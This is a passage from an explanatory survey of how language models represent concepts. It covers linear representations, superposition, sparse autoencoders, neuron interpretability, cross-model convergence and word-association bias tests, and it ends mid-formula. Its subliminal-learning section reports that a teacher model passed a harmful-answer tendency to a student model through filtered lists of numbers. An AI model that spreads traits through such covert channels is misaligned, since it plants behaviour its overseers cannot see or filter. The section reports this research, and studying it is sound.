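Sadeghi and Becker's last experiment indicates that steering can change answers a model was already close to changing, but does not supply knowledge it lacks. They steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The share of answers that became "I don't know" or an equivalent rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that had varied from one attempt to the next, but by only 2 to 5 points among wrong answers that the models had repeated consistently. Steering rarely produced the right answer, and when it did, a random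 vector usually did about as well.

### What would refute the hypothesis

Given results this uneven, Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question until the researcher states the model, the layer, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset. The feature then has a linear representation if some weights W and offset b keep the average error of the prediction Wh + b below a tolerance fixed in advance. Unlike "language models represent sentiment linearly", the claim "a linear probe at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B separates positive from negative Yelp reviews with at most 5% error" meets this standard, and a researcher could refute it in an afternoon if it were false.

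They also want researchers to say whether they are claiming that a network forms a representation or that it uses one. A probe can support the claim that the representation forms, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention that produces the predicted change in the output. On this view, a successful probe for gender in the last layer of one model does not support steering for honesty in the middle of another, although papers often cite the first kind of result to justify the second.

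Some of the counterexamples may not count against a broader version of the hypothesis. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued in 2024 that "linear" means that features combine by addition and grow by scaling, and that one feature may occupy several dimensions. Under this definition, the days of the week could lie on a circle without contradicting the hypothesis. Others have extended the theory to concepts that have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length and tests the idea on more than 900 concepts. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", a direction and a threshold. A concept like "bird" is the region where an activation passes the thresholds for all of the concept's attributes.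 These extensions let the hypothesis cover more cases but also make it harder to refute.

The results are less scattered than a list of separate tests would suggest. Billa's logit-lens scores from a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted which concepts could be steered in a Llama model with 8 billion, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Scores from one company's small model would not predict results in another company's larger one if every combination of model, layer, concept and dataset behaved differently. Something common to the models, or to the text they learned from, must make some concepts easier to encode as directions than others. Frequency in the training text is one possible explanation, but so far the evidence for it is only a correlation.

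## Many concepts in few dimensions, and concepts with curved shapes

If a network gives each concept its own direction, it needs many directions. A language model has to distinguish diseases, sports, legal terms, moods and the names of many people, yet an activation in a mid-sized model has only a few thousand numbers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network gets around this limit by giving concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which lets it store more concepts than it has dimensions.

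### Room and interference

Giving up exact right angles creates far more room than intuition suggests. For two random directions in d dimensions, the probability that their cosine is larger than ε, in either sign, is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A set of N directions contains fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is below N²·exp(−dε²/2). If that number is no greater than 1, at least one set of N directions must have no such pair at all. This holds up to

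N = exp(dε²/4)

With 4,096 dimensions, N is about 28,000 for cosines of up to 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for cosines of up to 0.2.

Representing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference, as an example with three concepts in two dimensions shows. Suppose skiing has the direction (1, 0), tax law (−0.5, 0.87) and baking (−0.5, −0.87). The three arrows are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The activation for a text is the sum of the arrows for its topics, and projecting it onto each arrow gives a reading for that topic.

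| Topics of the text | Activation | Skiing reading | Tax reading | Baking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skiing | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| skiing and tax law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a text about skiing alone, the other two readings should be zero but are −0.5. A network can easily correct this, because many of its units replace negative values with zero. When a text is about two topics, the readings for those topics still stand out but are half as strong. When it is about all three, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text about none of them.

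Interference grows in the same way in larger spaces. If k concepts with random directions are active in d dimensions, the reading for an absent concept has a typical error of about √(k/d). With 4,096 dimensions and 20 active concepts, this is 0.07, small enough to ignore. With 1,000 active concepts, it is 0.49, and about one absent concept in six would appear at least half present. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. Text meets this condition fairly well because most sentences are unrelated to most topics.

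Superposition would also explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. A transformer's neurons are the units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is one part of each layer. Each neuron computes a number from the activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the activation. Anthropic (2022) observed that some neurons respond to one clean feature, such as a left-facing curve in an image, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs.

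Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without it. In the simplest, the concept directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. If a network with two neurons stores skiing along (1, 1) and tax law along (1, −1), its first neuron responds to both topics, even though the two directions are perpendicular and the network has as many dimensions as concepts.

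### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers cannot recover concepts in superposition from the principal components, because a space never has more principal components than dimensions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder instead. It resembles the autoencoder that compressed the test scores, except that its middle layer is much wider than its input.

It takes an activation h and computes a code a with m entries, where m may be dozens of times the number of dimensions:

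a = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of the code has a vector d_i of length one, and the full set of these vectors is the dictionary. Researchers call it overcomplete because it has more vectors than the space has dimensions. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors plus a constant:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m + c

With so many vectors available, there are endless ways to rebuild any activation, so the loss includes a penalty on the size of the code:

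‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m)

The penalty drives most entries to zero. A popular variant, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which an entry has its highest values and labels the entry. The researcher can then check the label by steering.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet and found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its value, the model began writing about the bridge. Lee and colleagues list other entries from the same work for security flaws in code, gender bias, flattery and deception. They also point out that defining concepts by pairs of opposed words does not naturally extend to the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite. The sparse autoencoder found the bridge's entry without using such pairs.

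As a side effect, the penalty can favour combining concepts that often occur together. In the example with three topics, rebuilding the activation for skiing and tax law, (0.5, 0.87), from the two separate arrows takes two entries with value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single dictionary vector that points between the two arrows needs only one entry with value 1, for a penalty of λ. If ski resorts' tax disputes were a common subject, training would favour the combined vector even if the network represented the two concepts separately.

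### What goes wrong with the dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If the dictionary were a list of the network's own concepts, each seed should have produced much the same list. They found the same instability in several layers of three language models. TopK, the more advanced design, was less stable than the design with the penalty, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

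Features that recur across independently trained dictionaries appear to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another such dictionary. Stable features carried most of the signal needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. A researcher who finds a striking feature should therefore check that it recurs in a retrained dictionary before relying on it.

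Concepts also split as the dictionary grows. Suppose that activations for sports cars are (1, 0.3) and those for family cars are (1, −0.3). If the dictionary has only one vector for cars, that vector will be close to (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of about 0.09 for each type. With two vectors, it can represent each type exactly, still with one active entry at a time. A larger dictionary can split sports cars by make, and then by model, for the same reason. The loss does not determine a correct dictionary size, so the answer to whether a network has a concept of "car" or of fifty kinds of car depends on the researcher's settings.

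Even a large dictionary misses a lot of what a model represents. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that when a dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations at one layer of a language model, the model typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that the usual way of reporting the loss hides this, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0 but looks the same on a linear scale. A dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. The estimate of computing power is an informal extrapolation and concerns the dictionaries of 2024.

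Finally, dictionaries trained on networks with random weights also contain features with plausible labels, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these from features that reflect learning. Every word has its own embedding from the start, so a dictionary can have an entry that responds to the word "bridge" even if the network was never trained. A random network may also largely preserve the sparse structure of the text. A good label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept, and a comparison with an untrained copy would make that evidence stronger.

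### Circles, spirals and manifolds

Some of the trouble may come from assuming that every concept is a single direction. Weekdays and months are exceptions, and form circles in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If Monday is at angle zero and each day adds 360/7, or about 51, degrees, the first coordinate, the cosine of the angle, is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A researcher who projected on that axis alone would confuse them. The circle takes two coordinates and suits the concept well, because moving three steps around it from Friday leads to Monday, whereas a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

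Numbers have a cyclic part and a part that keeps growing. For two-digit addition, Lee and colleagues cite evidence of a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple spiral of this type is

n → (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The first coordinate records the size of the number, and the other two record its last digit. The numbers 23 and 33 have the same angle but different heights. Adding 5 to 27 rotates the angle by half a circle, from the angle for 7 to the angle for 2, the last digit of 32. In Llama 3 70B, the chemical elements also form a spiral. Older recurrent networks can store a token's position in concentric shells, where only distance from the origin encodes the position.

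Such a shape is called a representation manifold, the curve or surface that activations trace out as a concept takes all its possible values. The shape matters for steering. The midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no month, while the midpoint along the curve is April or October, depending on the direction.

A sparse autoencoder with one active entry can only divide such a curve into pieces. If the time of year is represented as a circle of radius one, with 12 dictionary vectors spaced evenly around it, no date is more than 15 degrees from the nearest vector, and the squared error is at most 0.067. With 24 vectors it is at most 0.017, so the entries split as the dictionary grows, as the car entries did. If the dates are spread evenly, the dictionary works equally well whether its first vector points to 1 January or 10 January,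 so different random seeds will lead to different entries, though all will lie in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in an artificial dataset with known features, where the dictionaries recovered the right subspace each time but divided it differently. Nobody has established how much of the instability in dictionaries for language models comes from curved concepts, and the many unstable features tied to rare surface forms suggest other causes as well.

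### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and most of his field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had co-written the 2020 article that introduced what became the standard example of superposition.

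Part of the problem was that researchers used to study a neuron by having a program generate the image that excited it most. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that these programs took shortcuts such as adding whiskers and fur, because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the noses of cars. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

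The standard example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Under the new interpretation, those neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, as many dogs and cars in photographs do. If the network had stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, later neurons would have to extract it from that combination, and Cammarata found none that do.

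His experiments with retraining go further than these reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been interpretable. After he improved the architecture, without changing the size or the data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. He also had one earlier layer retrained with 10 neurons instead of 480. Superposition predicts that unrelated things will share the few remaining neurons, but 高 reports that all ten stayed interpretable and covered more. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

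For language models, the evidence in the essay is more tentative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function extends to related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

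An explanation of this sort is easy to produce after the fact, since almost any two things have something in common. A better test is whether a description predicts when the neuron will fire on new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text, which seldom involves the neuron's topic. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Most of the neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, but some were polysemantic.

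Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass to zero, leaving 7.8%, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Their test left out one group that is always on. When inneratom-ai (2026) included it, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the share of neurons needed rose to 12% or 18%, depending on how the neurons are ranked. inneratom-ai also allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron has a clear label, a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

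Other researchers have reached similar views of neurons in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the activation instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on unrelated prompts about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part 2 of that work (2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers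 trained on labelled examples.

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects less enthusiastic reactions to the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not change his overall view of the field. The companion paper partly answers the charge that this is only a hunch. It does much less to answer Hilton's objection, because labelling each part of a model falls well short of explaining what the parts do together. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

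Both sides may be right about different spaces. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression far more. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, while the 28 layers have 8,192 neurons each, or 229,376 in total. Every neuron adds its own vector to the stream, and at most 3,072 of those vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap there even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Most probes and steering vectors in the literature work on the residual stream, so researchers who use them cannot assume that Cammarata's findings rule out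 interference there.

### Human and non-human concepts

A unit can be legible without matching any human concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

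Freiesleben concluded from the evidence available at the time that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts but do not store them in individual units. Units that supposedly represented a concept often responded to it only weakly and did not play its role. The non-human concepts likely include textures that help a network classify images but that people do not use. A network may also use a human concept in the wrong place, as when it uses snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

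Tigges and colleagues tested when a neuron fires and what removing it does, so their results bear on both of Freiesleben's conditions. The results weaken his conclusion about individual units, at least for the model they studied, but do not show that the concepts in those units are human. Anyone can follow the history of the neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", but nobody uses that group to classify things. On Freiesleben's definition, the group could still become a human concept if people found a use for it and began to talk about it.

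Whether superposition or Cammarata's account is correct affects how confidently a researcher can identify a non-human concept. An unfamiliar entry in a sparse autoencoder may be a concept without a name, part of a curved concept, or an artifact of the random seed. An unfamiliar neuron is at least part of the network itself, so other researchers can examine the same one. In both cases, the label comes from a person or a model trained on human text, and either will tend to choose the nearest familiar word. Researchers described the cat-and-car neuron with those two nouns for years before anyone tried describing it by a shape.

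## Do different networks learn the same space?

Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same text can end up with different latent spaces. A pattern that appears with one random seed but not another describes a single training run, so researchers cannot treat it as a fact about the data or the people who produced it. The dictionaries of sparse autoencoders vary between seeds in this way. Comparing the networks themselves is difficult because two latent spaces can look entirely different and still contain the same information.

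### Why single coordinates are arbitrary

A variational autoencoder generates images by drawing a random vector z from a standard Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution around the origin, and decoding it. The probability density of z is proportional to

exp(−‖z‖²/2)

The probability density of z depends only on its length. A rotation R changes directions but not lengths, so Rz has the same distribution as z. For any decoder g, we can define a second decoder g′(z) = g(R⁻¹z). Then g′(Rz) = g(z), so the second decoder produces the same images from the rotated vectors as the first does from the originals.

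Suppose the first decoder generates faces, with one coordinate controlling age and the other controlling the width of the smile. If R is a rotation by 45 degrees, raising the second decoder's first coordinate by 1 makes a face 0.71 units older and its smile 0.71 units narrower. Both decoders produce the same faces equally often, so we could not tell which has the right axes from any number of photographs.

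Factor analysis with more than one factor has the same freedom. The table shows how much two tests depend on each factor under two explanations of the same scores.

| Test | Verbal ability | Numerical ability | General ability | Leaning towards words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.28 |

With the verbal and numerical factors, the predicted correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.64. With the other two it is 0.85² − 0.28², which is also 0.64. The second pair of factors is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees, and both pairs fit any set of scores equally well. Researchers can fix the rotation by convention. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of requiring a triangular table of loadings, which means assuming that certain tests do not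 depend on certain factors. Spearman's g avoids the problem because it is a single factor, so only its sign can change.

Some researchers hoped that networks would find the right axes anyway. They wanted "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as the colour or position of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this. Let z have at least two coordinates, all independent, so that p(z) = p(z₁)·…·p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, and yet

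∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

A function can make every new coordinate depend on every old one while leaving the data looking the same. Rotating two Gaussian coordinates by 45 degrees does this. For other distributions, one can stretch each coordinate until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. So for any model with perfectly separated factors, there is another model that mixes them all and fits the data equally well.

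The theorem doesn't rule out that a network's design or training method could favour the right axes. Locatello and colleagues tested this possibility by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method together with the strength of its penalty explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

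The numbers inside an MLP cannot be rotated freely, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron's number separately and a rotation would change the result. Cammarata's neurons can therefore have meanings of their own even if individual coordinates of the residual stream do not.

### When equal predictions fix the space

Language models leave less freedom than the decoders, because a model has to assign a probability to every word after every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two models with identical predictions have the same final activations up to a linear map. Like Park and colleagues' proof, theirs starts from the log-odds between two words a and b, h(x) · (γ(a) − γ(b)). If two models make the same predictions, these log-odds must agree:

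h′(x) · (γ′(a) − γ′(b)) = h(x) · (γ(a) − γ(b))

For activations with M entries, choose M pairs of words and make their differences the columns of the matrices L′ and L. The M equations then become L′ᵀh′(x) = Lᵀh(x), and so

h′(x) = A h(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

The same matrix A works for every text. The argument holds only if both L′ and L are invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least M + 1 words whose vectors spread over the whole space, and a language model's vocabulary is usually many times larger than that.

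In an experiment with four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers matched one another much more closely than the earlier layers did, as expected from a proof about last layers. In small image networks, the match improved with more training data and larger network size.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models with different numbers of dimensions and examined what it implies for concept directions. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, then under suitable conditions it is parallel in every model with the same predictions. This is because a linear map keeps parallel arrows parallel.

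No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions, however. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the difference between two models' predictions can be as small as you like while no linear map relates their activations. For example, suppose a classifier with two-dimensional activations places cats in the east, dogs in the north, cars in the west and trucks in the south, and a second classifier swaps dogs and cars. In both, the correct class gets a score of 10, the two classes at right angles to it get 0, and the opposite class gets −10. A class at right angles then has a probability of about 0.00005, so the swap changes no probability by more than that. But no linear map relates the two sets of activations, because linear maps keep opposite directions opposite, and cats and cars are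 opposite each other in the first classifier but at right angles in the second.

In this example, the tiny probabilities of wrong answers show which classes resemble each other, but they hardly affect the loss. Nielsen and colleagues found real classifiers, trained on a standard set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, that had similar accuracy but clearly dissimilar representations. Text should constrain a model more, since many words can follow the same context and the model has to get all their probabilities right. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks also had more similar representations.

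### Which properties researchers can compare

A researcher can draw a general conclusion from a property of one network's space only if the property stays the same under every change the researcher regards as harmless. Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is incomplete until it specifies these changes, and they list the properties that each kind of change preserves.

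| Changes regarded as harmless | What survives |
|---|---|
| any invertible linear map, plus a shift | parallel differences, the dimension of a subspace, whether a linear probe can read a property |
| rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | all of these, plus angles, cosines between directions and nearest neighbours |
| rotation and a shift | all of these, plus lengths and distances |

None of these transformations preserves individual coordinates. Rotations preserve cosines, but general linear maps do not, and Roeder and colleagues' theorem allows two models' representations to differ by a general linear map. The cosine between the directions for gender and nursing could therefore differ between two language models with identical outputs, as with gender and French earlier.

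A researcher can still report such a cosine as a fact about one trained network. Yao and colleagues argue that to claim more, she has to show that the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs. This is a reasonable demand, and few studies meet it. Allowing more changes doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because it can make the comparison meaningless. If activations have at least as many entries as there are inputs, a linear map can usually turn one model's activations into any other's, so almost every pair of networks would count as equivalent.

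### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Huh and colleagues' main experiment used captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The score was higher for language models that were better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 images, chance would give 10/1,023, or about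 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot still to explain.

Huh and colleagues also offered a reason for convergence, based on the pointwise mutual information (PMI) that word2vec factorises. If every event in the world corresponded to exactly one picture and exactly one caption, two pictures would occur together exactly as often as their captions. The PMI tables would then be identical, and networks that learn PMI would end up with the same similarities. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this agreement follows directly from the assumption of a perfect correspondence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions do not correspond so neatly; no image, for example, conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Images cannot convey most other attitudes either, so agreement between vision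 and language models is poor evidence about how networks represent attitudes.

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tested a stronger form of the hypothesis by translating between the embedding spaces of different text models without any paired examples. They had embeddings of different texts from each model, so they could not fit a map directly from one space to the other. Instead they trained networks to send each model's embeddings into a common space and out again. The training penalised translations that a second network could distinguish from the target model's real embeddings, and round trips that did not return to the starting vector. For the best pairs of models, the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the true one reached 0.92. The shape of the two sets of embeddings was therefore enough to align them. However, most of the models had learned from similar collections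 of text.

### Re-tests against chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured and removed two biases in the raw scores used to compare networks. The first affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' full tables of similarities. Even unrelated activations get a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. The second arises because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their raw scores would rise even if the models were not converging.

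The remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they belong to the wrong images, find the best match between layers again, and repeat this many times. If c is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, a real score s becomes

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 shrinks to 0.125. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's skill fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry.

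But CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole space, while the neighbour score compares only which items are close, within small regions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences with a measure that covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. It links the two closest items, then the next closest pair that joins two separate groups, and so on until all 1,024 items form a single tree. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did.

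They then weighted each shared link or neighbour, giving it less weight the more the two models' distances differed. On the most lenient setting, where a 10% mismatch hardly matters, about 85% of the original scores remained. On a setting where the same mismatch reduces the weight almost to zero, less than 6% remained. So the models agree far more on which items are near each other than on how near they are.

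Even this agreement may be coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car is probably some other vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in larger collections. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62, so a larger collection does not by itself push scores close to zero. In a large collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same make.

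When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, using the nearest 1% of items, the agreement stayed stable. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words, which suggests that missing detail is not the main obstacle. The tree built by You and colleagues also connects only 1,024 items, so the same doubt applies to it. These results are consistent with vision and language models sharing broad categories but arranging the items within them differently. Two language models have much more in common, and they are the relevant comparison for most questions about human tendencies.

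### A shared world or shared text

Networks might converge because they all represent the same world, or because they all learn from what people chose to write and photograph. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Huh and colleagues mapped colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and the result roughly matched both the map in language models and the layout of human colour perception. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports signs of convergence among networks that learn to predict the same environment, although their architecture limits how far they converge.

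Other results suggest that the alignment comes from human text. Vision models that had learned from captions matched language models better than other vision models did. Koepke and colleagues expect agreement on broad categories because the training data from the internet overlap. Calibration by shuffling shows that the alignment is not chance, but it cannot rule out a human habit that affects both photographs and captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore warns against mistaking spurious correlations for a shared reality.

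To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to vary the world and the text separately. She could simulate a town where accidents are equally common everywhere, and have it described by narrators who all believe the north is dangerous. One network would be trained on sensor records of the town, and others on texts by separate groups of narrators. If the text networks agreed with the sensor network, the agreement would come from the world. It would come from the narrators' shared belief if the text networks agreed only with one another and placed the north near danger. The re-tests could not separate the explanations because they used finished models whose training data the researchers did not control.

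Researchers who study attitudes want to find beliefs shared in the training text, and agreement among language models helps rule out the possibility that a result is an accident of one model's random seed. But ten models trained on largely the same web pages are more like ten readings of one survey than ten surveys, so their agreement doesn't provide ten times the evidence about society.

### A trait that passes through numbers

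In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a language model can pass its tendencies to a copy of itself using lists of numbers, through patterns that come from the network rather than from people. They called this subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A tendency to give harmful answers passed through numbers in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

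The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation explains why a common starting point matters. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's training shift them by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this change with the teacher's own shift is

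Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The imitation may also pass on traits unrelated to the input. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

The number lists contained a pattern that no human reader would notice but that affected behaviour. A researcher who discovered it with a model from the teacher's family might mistake it for a hidden property of the numbers. Training a student from an unrelated family on the same lists would reveal the mistake, because that student would probably show no new interest in owls.

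## Social and cultural associations in word and model geometry

Research on social associations looks for patterns in a latent space that match what people think, unlike the pattern that passed a preference for owls from one model to another, which no person shares. This research began with simple word vectors and a test that psychologists had designed for human participants.

### From reaction times to cosines

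In 1998 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures associations by how quickly people sort words. In one round, participants press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. In a second round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take the difference as a sign that people associate flowers with pleasantness. Because participants don't have to state an opinion, the test can detect associations they would not report.

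Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is the difference between two average cosines:

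s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

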